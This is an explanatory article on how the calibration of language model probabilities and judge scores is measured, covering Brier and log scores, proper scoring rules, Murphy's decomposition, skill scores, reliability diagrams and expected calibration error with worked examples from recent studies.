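# Measuring the calibration of language model judgements on arguments, forecasts and evidence

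## What does it mean for a model's judgement to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives ten claims an 80% chance of being true is calibrated on them if eight turn out true, overconfident if only six do, and underconfident if all ten do. Researchers studied calibration in weather forecasters long before they studied it in large language models. People now ask these models how likely an event is, how strong an argument is and how far to trust a study. A model will nearly always give a number, but only testing can show whether people should take it at face value.

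A. P. Dawid gives the classic definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. This definition requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes, not the "true" probability of rain on a particular day, which Dawid doubted anyone could determine. For language models, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes the condition as Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence that the model states, and Z is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

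Calibration is therefore a property of a set of judgements, and a single judgement can't be calibrated unless it is made with complete certainty. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that seven correct answers out of ten at 70% confidence make a perfectly calibrated set, even though the confidence in each answer is off by 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. The ten-claim example is fine as a definition but would be nearly worthless as a test. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true 80% of the time in the long run will see exactly eight out of ten come true in only about 30% of such batches, and six or fewer in roughly one batch in eight.

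### Accuracy and discrimination

A model can be calibrated even if its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, is below 50%. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers 30% of its questions correctly and reports 30% confidence in every answer.

A reasonably accurate model can still state poorly judged probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to fifteen models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 generations. It scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, on which lower is better. Five of the fifteen did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence, and these included models with reasonable accuracy. The paper's headline result, that the most accurate model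 was not the best calibrated, is weaker than it sounds, because the two models have the same Brier score to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards more than calibration.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities or scores to the cases that turn out true or better, regardless of the exact numbers. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher number than a random false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three forecasters judge the same twenty claims, ten of which are true.

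| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% for all twenty | Yes | 0.5 |
| Sorter | 80% for ten claims (eight true), 20% for the other ten (two true) | Yes | 0.8 |
| Overconfident sorter | 99% and 1% for the same two groups | No | 0.8 |

A forecaster who gives every claim the same probability, equal to the base rate (the share of claims in the set that are true), is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't learn from the forecasts which claims to believe. Dawid's example is a forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day of the year. In research on scientific evidence, *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) makes the same point about a forecaster who assigns every study a 0.30 chance of replicating when 30% of them do.

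The two sorters divide the claims identically, so they have the same discrimination and, if forced to answer yes or no, the same accuracy of 80%. They differ only in the probabilities they assign. That difference is costly to anyone who bets on the 99%, but it is easier to fix than the constant forecaster's fault. A reader who knows the record can replace 99% with 80% and 1% with 20%, but no relabelling can separate claims that were all given the same probability. The 1% forecasts are also overconfident, because they amount to 99% confidence in "no", and "no" is right 80% of the time.

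In real measurements too, confidence signals with similar calibration can differ in resolution (how far outcomes differ between cases with different stated probabilities). *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of obtaining a confidence from a model. Their average calibration errors were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But a consensus signal taken from the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the confidence the model wrote out. The comparison is rough because the three signals covered somewhat different sets of questions.

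A predictor can have good calibration and good discrimination and still not help someone decide which of two rival answers to a question to believe. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a predictor that bases its confidence on how hard each question is and ignores the answer. It does well on both measures, but it assigns the same confidence to both rival answers.

A model can also be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. A model with large errors in both directions could have a signed gap of zero. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that no model could know the answer to, such as the colour of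 a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Better-calibrated models were also underconfident on those questions, because they defaulted to 25% confidence but guessed right far more often than that.

### Reference labels for events, arguments and evidence

Measuring calibration requires a reference label, which is what the judgement is compared with. Depending on the kind of judgement, the label may be a resolved event, a verified answer or a human expert's rating.

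For a forecast of an event, such as rain in Denver, the label is whether the event happens. The forecaster has to wait for the outcome, and somebody has to word the question so that the outcome is clear, but after that people have little reason to dispute the label.

Arguments never resolve in this way. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) deal with questions that have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. They assume that people can judge an argument about such a question more reliably than its conclusion. They therefore collected position texts and critiques of them, and experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions and overall.

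One of the positions is an argument that is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This critique is mistaken because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The reference label here is an opinion, though a careful one, and experts do not always agree this closely.

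Researchers can check a model's grade for a body of evidence against a methodological standard or against what happens when somebody runs the study again. One such standard is the GRADE system, which medical guideline panels use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The two checks can disagree, because a careful study may fail to replicate through bad luck and a sloppy one may happen to find a real effect. A model that is calibrated against the standard therefore need not be calibrated against replication.

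The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) tested automated predictions against whether claims replicated. Ten teams built systems that scored 132 claims from the social and behavioural sciences from 0 to 1 for how likely each was to replicate. In the first round, every team had a worse Brier score than it would have had by giving every claim 0.5. Nearly all the models beat that baseline in the second round, according to a later write-up of the same name.

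The claims in the third round came from another replication project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams may have anchored on the earlier replication rate, which was about ten percentage points higher than the rate for the new claims. This is weak evidence, because the round had only 41 claims. But any forecaster who has learned one base rate will be miscalibrated where the base rate is different, even if they are still as good at telling good studies from bad.

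### Probability, quality score and confidence

Suppose a model reads a study and returns "0.7". The number could be the probability that the study's main claim is true, a mark for the study's quality, or the model's confidence that its own verdict on the study is right. People often confuse these, partly because all three can be written as a number between 0 and 1.

The probability that a claim is true, the quality of the study behind it, and a judge's confidence in its rating of that quality can differ widely without any of them being wrong. For example, a small, badly run experiment might find that people who miss a night's sleep feel tired the next day. The claim is almost certainly true, so its probability might be 0.98, but the study deserves perhaps 0.1 for quality. A judge could be 95% confident that an expert panel would also give the study a low mark.

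For the probability, calibration has the meaning given at the outset: of the claims that the model puts at 70%, about 70% are true.

For quality scores, which are not frequencies, calibration means agreement with expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues say that where absolute scores matter, a model's 0.9 should correspond to an expert's rating of roughly 0.9. This requires a scale with a fixed meaning, which their rubric is meant to provide. A strength of 0.5, for example, means roughly that the critique removes half of a reader's belief in the claims it attacks, not that it has a 50% chance of being sound. The rubric's correctness scores mix the two notions, since 0.5 may mean either that half of a critique's statements are wrong or that the rater is evenly split about a single doubtful one.

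When quality scores are miscalibrated, they are often simply too harsh or too lenient. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) notes that some model judges (language models that grade, compare or rate texts) may consistently score above or below human raters. Many measures of agreement cannot detect this. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI reports results on the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, which has grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. That correlation would not change if the model halved all its ratings, so a high correlation is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration. Cooper and colleagues also measured squared error, which does depend on the level of the scores. By that measure, only a few frontier models of 2025 did better than giving every critique the dataset's average rating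 of a little over 0.3, which is equivalent to always forecasting the base rate.

A judge's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct. Psychologists have long asked people for this probability directly. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* opens by asking which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and then how probable it is that the chosen answer is correct. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, define the same quantity for a model that decides whether a student's answer meets a requirement. If M(x) is the model's verdict on case x and T(x) is the correct verdict, confidence should estimate P(M(x) = T(x) | x). Confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence match the reference label.

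For a yes-or-no question, a judge's confidence in its answer can be converted into a probability that the claim is true, and vice versa. A judge who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true should answer "false" with 90% confidence, and it would be a mistake to read that 90% as the probability that the claim is true. A rating on a scale has no such conversion, and someone must first decide what counts as right, such as landing within 0.1 of the experts' average. The Aunt Dahlia case therefore shows a bad quality score but cannot show overconfidence, because we can't tell from Claude Opus 4's 0.9 rating of the critique how sure the model was of that rating.

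Model judges tend to report high confidence when researchers ask for it. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes judges whose confidence overstates their correctness. In the grading study, the models' verdicts were right about 70% to 78% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and model size. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled the confidence values that models reported with those computed from the models' word probabilities, and 86% of the pooled values were above 0.8.

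### Why it matters in practice

A model's confidence is most directly useful for deciding when to defer to a person. A school might accept a model's grade whenever its confidence is at least 90% and send the rest to a teacher. If the accepted grades are right only 75% of the time, a quarter of the grades that no teacher checks are wrong. Discrimination also matters, because it determines how much of the grading the model can take over. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used self-reported confidence to calculate what share of answers their larger models could grade alone while keeping errors to 10%. The share was 31% for one set of short science answers and under 4% for long chemistry answers.

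Calibration also determines how much weight to give a model's advice relative to other advice. A doctor who hears 90% from a model and 60% from a colleague needs to know whether the two use numbers in the same way. The doctor can correct for a bias only if she knows about it, so a known bias does limited harm. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that if it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster states 30%, listeners should treat that forecaster's 30% as 20%.

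The hardest case is when nobody can check the answer, as with most philosophical questions and many about the distant future. A user then has only the model's stated confidence and its record on other questions, and that record may not carry over. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model whose average calibration error in Portuguese was 0.045 overall but 0.312 on the group of cases labelled "datetime". Small groups inflate this measure, which explains part of the difference but, according to the paper, not all of it. Anyone who relied on the overall figure for those cases would have trusted the model far too much. That problem could be found because the answers were available, but on a question nobody can check, a similar one could go unnoticed.

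## How is a stated probability scored?

Once the answers are known, a scoring rule turns each stated probability and its outcome into a number. The average over many questions measures how good the probabilities were. Most studies of language models use the Brier score, the logarithmic score or both.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a grading system can tempt forecasters into "playing the system", which means forecasting something other than what they expect because it earns a better grade. Brier wanted a rule that would give them no reason to do this. For a yes-or-no question with stated probability p and outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the modern form of the rule is

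Brier score = (p − y)²

I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, or log loss, in 1952. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(p) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

Lower Brier and log scores are better, though many papers flip the sign and treat the score as a reward. A forecaster who gives a claim an 80% probability gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22 if the claim is true, and 0.64 and 1.61 if it is false.

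Brier scores from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same version of the score. Brier originally added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain". The two errors are always equal, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones. For questions with more than two possible answers, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) sums the squared errors over the answers, while *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) averages them. A forecast of 25% for each of four answers scores 0.75 by the first method and 0.1875 by the second.

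### Why the honest probability scores best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and states p. If the event happens, the Brier score is (1 − p)², and if it does not, the score is p². The forecaster therefore expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster expects the best score from stating exactly what they believe.

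The squaring is essential because absolute error, |p − y|, encourages forecasters to exaggerate. A forecaster who is 70% sure and says so expects an absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the same forecaster claims to be certain, the expected error falls to 0.30, because the error is 0 in 70% of cases and 1 in the rest.

| Stated probability (belief: 0.7) | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
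|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under absolute error, a forecaster minimises their expected error by reporting 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below it. A developer who trained a model to minimise absolute error would therefore be training it to claim certainty even when it is unsure.

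Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, and absolute error is not proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If an event happens, forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as right, so a forecaster who believes 51% has the same expected score whichever they report. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that several papers on model forecasting report accuracy, and they recommend it only as a sanity check.

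Gneiting and Raftery also give a method for constructing proper rules, building on work by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. It starts with a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that sags like a hanging chain. For each stated probability p, a straight line touches the curve at p. The line's height at 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the reward if it does not. A forecaster with belief q then expects a reward equal to the line's height at q. The line lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so the forecaster does best by choosing p = q. Technicalities aside, every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no questions comes from such a curve. The curve −p(1 − p) produces the Brier score with its sign flipped, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) does the same for the log score. Infinitely many other curves also work, so we can't choose a rule on propriety alone.

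### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A single Brier score mixes calibration with other things. Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), separated them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a model judges twenty claims. It gives a probability of 90% to ten of them, seven of which are true, and 20% to the other ten, one of which is true. Eight of the twenty claims are true, so the base rate is 0.4.

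The reliability term is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so a calibrated forecaster has a value of zero. Here the gaps are 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the average of their squares is 0.025.

Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate. The observed frequencies of 0.7 and 0.1 are both 0.3 away from the base rate of 0.4, so the resolution is 0.09. A higher value is better.

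Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. It depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is then 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.175, which equals the average of the twenty squared errors.

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that reliability and resolution are also differences between the scores of three forecasters. The model itself scores 0.175. Replacing its 90% with 70% and its 20% with 10% would lower the score to 0.15. A forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40% would score 0.24. Reliability is the amount that miscalibration adds to the model's score (0.175 − 0.15), and resolution is the amount by which the corrected forecasts improve on the base rate (0.24 − 0.15). Analysts can split the log score in the same way.

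A low Brier score does not prove good calibration. In this example, the forecaster who always says 40% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while the miscalibrated model gets a lower score of 0.175 because its resolution more than makes up for its miscalibration. In a review of calibration metrics, Lane writes that low Brier scores mean a model is well calibrated, which is not true in general.

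The score also depends on the questions, often more than on the forecaster. By the formula for the expected score, stating a probability 0.1 away from the true one worsens the score by only 0.01 on average. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, compares this with a change in the true probability. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecaster states it exactly both times, the expected score worsens by 0.07.

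Hoessly also simulated patients whose true risks were known. Forecasts of osteoporosis, which had a base rate of 7% in the underlying data, scored 0.064 even though every stated probability was 0.1 too high. Forecasts of smoking, which had a base rate of 26%, scored 0.168 even though every probability was exactly right. Lower scores are better, so someone who compared only the two scores would choose the forecaster whose probabilities were wrong.

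Even a perfect forecaster does not score 0 on uncertain events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect forecaster averages about 0.167. On a question with a settled answer, such as which of two canals is longer, a forecaster who knows the answer can score 0. But a score near 0 on a set of real forecasts is reason to suspect that there was an error or that the forecaster already knew the outcomes.

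Murphy's terms are also affected by chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made ten forecasts at 90% and ten at 20% would on average get a reliability term of 0.0125, half the value in the example, because observed frequencies in groups of ten often differ from the true probabilities. For a similar reason, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split overstates how much recalibration could improve a score.

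If every forecast has a different probability, each forms a group of one with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score, as Lane points out. Analysts avoid this by putting similar probabilities into bins, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the original score. The problem is smaller for verbalised confidence, which often clusters around a few values. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives 0.95 and 1.00 as examples.

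### Where the two scores disagree

The Brier and log scores are both best in expectation when a forecaster reports the true probability, but they can rank two wrong reports differently. In an example that Hoessly discusses, an event has a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 25%. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.10 against 0.1125 (lower is better). The 25% forecast has the better expected log score, 0.40 against infinity, because a 0% forecast receives an infinite loss if the event happens. Most people who had to prepare for the event would prefer the 25% forecast.

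The Brier and log scores differ most for confident errors. A model that gives 90% to a false claim has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3. At 99% the scores are 0.98 and 4.6, and at 99.9% they are 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit.

Language models are sometimes wrong when they state 100%, and one such error makes the average log score infinite. Researchers therefore clip the probabilities before scoring them. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, clip at 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst score to 6.9. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* uses a limit of one in a million, which allows a score of 13.8. If 1% of a model's answers are wrong but stated with 100% confidence, they add 0.07 to its average log score under the first limit and 0.14 under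 the second. Either amount is larger than the 0.045 difference in average log score between Turtel and colleagues' untrained model and their best trained one. Log scores from papers with different limits are therefore hard to compare.

Some ways of clipping also make the score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026) gives a counterexample for a log score that puts a floor of 0.001 under the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who is 99.8% sure has an expected penalty of 0.0144 for saying 99.8% and 0.0138 for saying 100%. This happens because the floor limits the penalty for being wrong, while the score for being right keeps improving until the stated probability reaches 100%. The flaw is small because it only affects forecasters who are more than about 99.7% sure. Clipping the stated probability at both ends, as Turtel and colleagues do, avoids it, and the Brier score needs no clipping.

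Wrong reference labels are another problem for the log score, because they can give a confident, correct forecast an enormous penalty. Paleka and colleagues consider a case where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. A forecaster who knows every true probability then gets a better expected log score by never going below about 9% or above about 91%. The average gain is less than 1% of the score, but it still gives forecasters an incentive to understate their confidence. The 5% error rate is realistic, as Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved with an automated search tool.

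The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected Brier score is worse by 0.000081. Saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by the same amount. The log score penalizes the first mistake nearly ninety times as much as the second. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that this weakness can make naive systems look good when one outcome is rare.

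Rare events also have little effect on a Brier score averaged over mixed questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine fifty questions with a base rate of 50% and fifty with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. Another, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the other questions, gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10.

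When a question has more than two possible answers, the log score depends only on the probability given to the correct one. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a 1966 proof that no other proper score has this property. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. If a forecaster gives 60% to the correct answer out of four, the Brier score, summed over all four answers, is 0.21 if the other 40% is spread evenly and 0.32 if it all goes to one wrong answer.

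The choice of score also matters when developers use it to train a model. Turtel and colleagues trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with five different proper scores as the reward and tested the results on 965 questions about news events. The model trained on the log score had the lowest expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies), at 0.043. The model trained on the Brier score had an error of 0.057 but slightly better discrimination. A third score, which is most sensitive to probabilities near 50%, only reduced the error from the original model's 0.110 to 0.095. The main comparison used only one training run per score, so the difference between the log and Brier results may be due to chance.

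The log score can favour wrong answers if a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and then subtracts the Brier or log score of the stated confidence. With the Brier score, if the stated confidence equals the probability p of being right, the expected reward is p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always does better. With the log score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model would get a higher expected reward by choosing the wrong answer.

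For evaluation, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and a separate measure of calibration. This is sensible because a model's lead on all three is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one.

### Baselines and skill scores

A Brier score of 0.175 is hard to interpret unless you know what an unskilled forecaster would have scored on the same questions. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, whatever happens. One who knows the base rate b and always states it gets b(1 − b), which is 0.24 for a base rate of 40%, 0.09 for 10% and 0.0475 for 5%. So on questions about rare events, even a score of 0.05 may show no ability.

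Someone who guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions and reports 25% confidence is right a quarter of the time. Their expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which is the base-rate formula with b = 0.25. The worst model that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested scored 0.367. It would have scored 0.25, which is better, by giving the same answers and reporting 50% confidence in each.

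The base rate is usually a more demanding baseline than 50%. In Turtel and colleagues' test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The untrained model's 0.186 is 0.064 better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but only 0.018 better than the base-rate score. The comparison with the base rate is a little unfair to the model, since nobody knows the exact rate in advance. Brier made this point with ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. On the modern scale, always saying 30% would have scored 0.21, but using a historical rate of 20% would have scored 0.22.

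A skill score expresses the comparison with a baseline as a single number. For the Brier score it is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts that only match the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have a negative skill. The model with the twenty claims has a skill of 1 − 0.175/0.24 = 0.27 relative to the base rate. In Murphy's terms, skill relative to the base rate is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. Reliability here is the loss from miscalibration, so a forecaster beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than that loss. Turtel and colleagues' untrained model has a skill of 0.09, and the model they trained on the Brier score has a skill of 0.19. If the baseline were 50% instead, the untrained model's skill would be 0.26, so a skill score means little unless the paper names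 its baseline.

Skill scores adjust for the base rate but not for how predictable the individual events are. Hoessly simulated two sets of events that both had a base rate of 50%. In the first, the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who made errors of up to 0.2 in either direction had a Brier score of 0.179. In the second, the true probabilities were closer to 50%, and a forecaster who stated them exactly had a Brier score of 0.200. The first forecaster was less accurate about the probabilities but had the higher skill score, 0.28 compared with 0.20. For tosses of a fair coin, a forecaster who stated the true probability every time would have a skill score of 0.

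Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The effect can be large if evaluators calculate skill separately for each question. Suppose the baseline forecast is 30% and a forecaster believes the event has a 50% chance. The baseline's Brier score is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers makes the same error count more than five times as much when the event does not happen, so the forecaster gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 16%. Evaluators can largely avoid this by averaging the scores over many questions before dividing. Murphy showed that, for the Brier score, the benefit of reporting a probability other than one's true belief then becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

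## How is a reliability diagram drawn and read?

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against the probabilities that a forecaster gave them. A Brier score measures how good the forecasts were overall, while the diagram shows which probabilities were too high or too low. Meteorologists were tabulating these frequencies by 1920 and plotting them by the 1970s, as Błasiok and Nakkiran recount in *Smooth ECE* (2024).

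### Drawing the diagram

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five models and asked for the probability that each question would resolve "yes". Drawing the diagram for one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, takes four steps:

1. Sort the forecasts by stated probability and group them into bins, in this case ten bins of equal width.
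2. For each bin, calculate the mean stated probability and the observed frequency, which is the share of its questions that resolved "yes".
3. Plot one point per bin, with the mean stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Add the diagonal, where a calibrated forecaster's points would lie.
4. Show how many forecasts each bin holds, often as a small histogram underneath, and draw an interval around each point.

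| Bin | Forecasts | Mean stated | Observed | Gap | 95% interval for observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 36 | 0.054 | 0.194 | −0.140 | 0.10–0.35 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 32 | 0.151 | 0.188 | −0.037 | 0.09–0.35 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 42 | 0.248 | 0.333 | −0.085 | 0.21–0.48 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 31 | 0.359 | 0.355 | +0.004 | 0.21–0.53 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 36 | 0.439 | 0.333 | +0.106 | 0.20–0.50 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34 | 0.566 | 0.353 | +0.213 | 0.21–0.52 |
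| 0.6–0.7 | 29 | 0.641 | 0.724 | −0.083 | 0.54–0.85 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 24 | 0.751 | 0.542 | +0.209 | 0.35–0.72 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 16 | 0.854 | 0.688 | +0.166 | 0.44–0.86 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.946 | 0.700 | +0.246 | 0.48–0.85 |

The gap is the mean stated probability minus the observed frequency. The intervals come from applying Wilson's formula for a proportion to Nel's counts.

Some papers place each point at the centre of its bin, which Lane advises against. Suppose a model always assigns 99% confidence to its answers and is right 95% of the time. A point at the centre of the top bin, 0.95, would lie on the diagonal, so the diagram would not show the model's overconfidence.

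A confidence interval, as in the table, surrounds the observed frequency and covers the true rates that could plausibly have produced it. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and covers the points that a calibrated forecaster could plausibly have produced. An analyst draws the band by treating the stated probabilities as true, simulating an outcome for each forecast, redrawing the diagram and repeating this many times. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, offer both and caution that both assume independent cases. Ten forecasts about one election can all fail for the same reason, which makes the interval too narrow. Nel reduced this problem by taking at most two questions from any recurring series.

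### Reading the shapes

If the horizontal axis shows the probability of an event, overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal. Events given 5% happen more often than that, and events given 95% happen less often. Underconfidence makes the curve steeper, so events given 30% might happen 10% of the time and events given 70% might happen 90% of the time. A curve parallel to the diagonal but below it means the stated probabilities are too high by a constant amount, and one above it means they are too low. A forecaster who has learned the wrong base rate tends to produce this kind of shift. A horizontal line means events happen equally often whatever probability the forecaster gives.

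Claude Opus 4.5's curve is too flat. The mean stated probability lies outside the interval in four of the ten bins. For a calibrated forecaster, this would happen in about one bin in twenty. The high point in the 0.6–0.7 bin doesn't fit this pattern, but it is based on only 29 questions and is probably due to chance.

The shapes are different if the axis shows a model's confidence in its own answer. Overconfidence then puts the whole curve below the diagonal, and underconfidence puts it above. A reader therefore has to know which number is on the axis, and Nel's diagram for GPT-5.2 seems to mix confidence in the answer with the probability of "yes". It shows only one forecast below 50%. In the top bin, the mean stated probability is 96%, but only 34% of the questions resolved "yes". Nel concludes that the model was right only 34% of the time when it was nearly certain.

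That can't be correct. If GPT-5.2 had judged "yes" more likely on 299 of the 300 questions, it would have been right about 40% of the time, because 40% resolved "yes". It was right 65% of the time. It must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in "no", although the prompt asked for the probability of "yes". Another table in the same paper gives an error rate of 28% for answers with more than 90% confidence, so the model was overconfident by about 24 percentage points in that range, not 62.

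### Putting a number on the gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into the average size of the gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. Claude Opus 4.5's ECE is 0.120, so its stated probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. It is useful when poor calibration in one range of probabilities could do serious harm, but it often comes from a bin with few forecasts, because small bins have the largest chance errors. In this case it is 0.246 and comes from a bin of 20 questions.

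The signed calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, and it can be calculated without bins. Claude Opus 4.5's mean confidence in its own answers was 73.8% and its accuracy was 69.3%, so its gap was +4.5 points. GPT-5.2's gap was +14.8 points, far less than the ECE of 0.395 (39.5 points) that Nel reports for it.

For event probabilities, the same subtraction measures a lean towards "yes" or "no", not overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.5's mean probability of "yes" was 44%, and 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so the gap of +4 points shows a slight lean towards "yes". This gap is much smaller than the ECE of 12 points because the negative gaps at low probabilities offset the positive ones at high probabilities. ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap calculated from the same data.

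### Why ECE misleads

ECE depends on the bins, and researchers have no agreed way to choose them. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, note that most papers use 10, 15 or 20. Some papers use bins of equal width, and others use equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bins.

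The number of bins can also change a comparison. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared verbalised confidence with a confidence read from the model's internal activations, on the same 842 questions. With fifteen bins, verbalised confidence appeared clearly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.050, but with ten bins the ECEs were almost equal, at 0.033 and 0.034.

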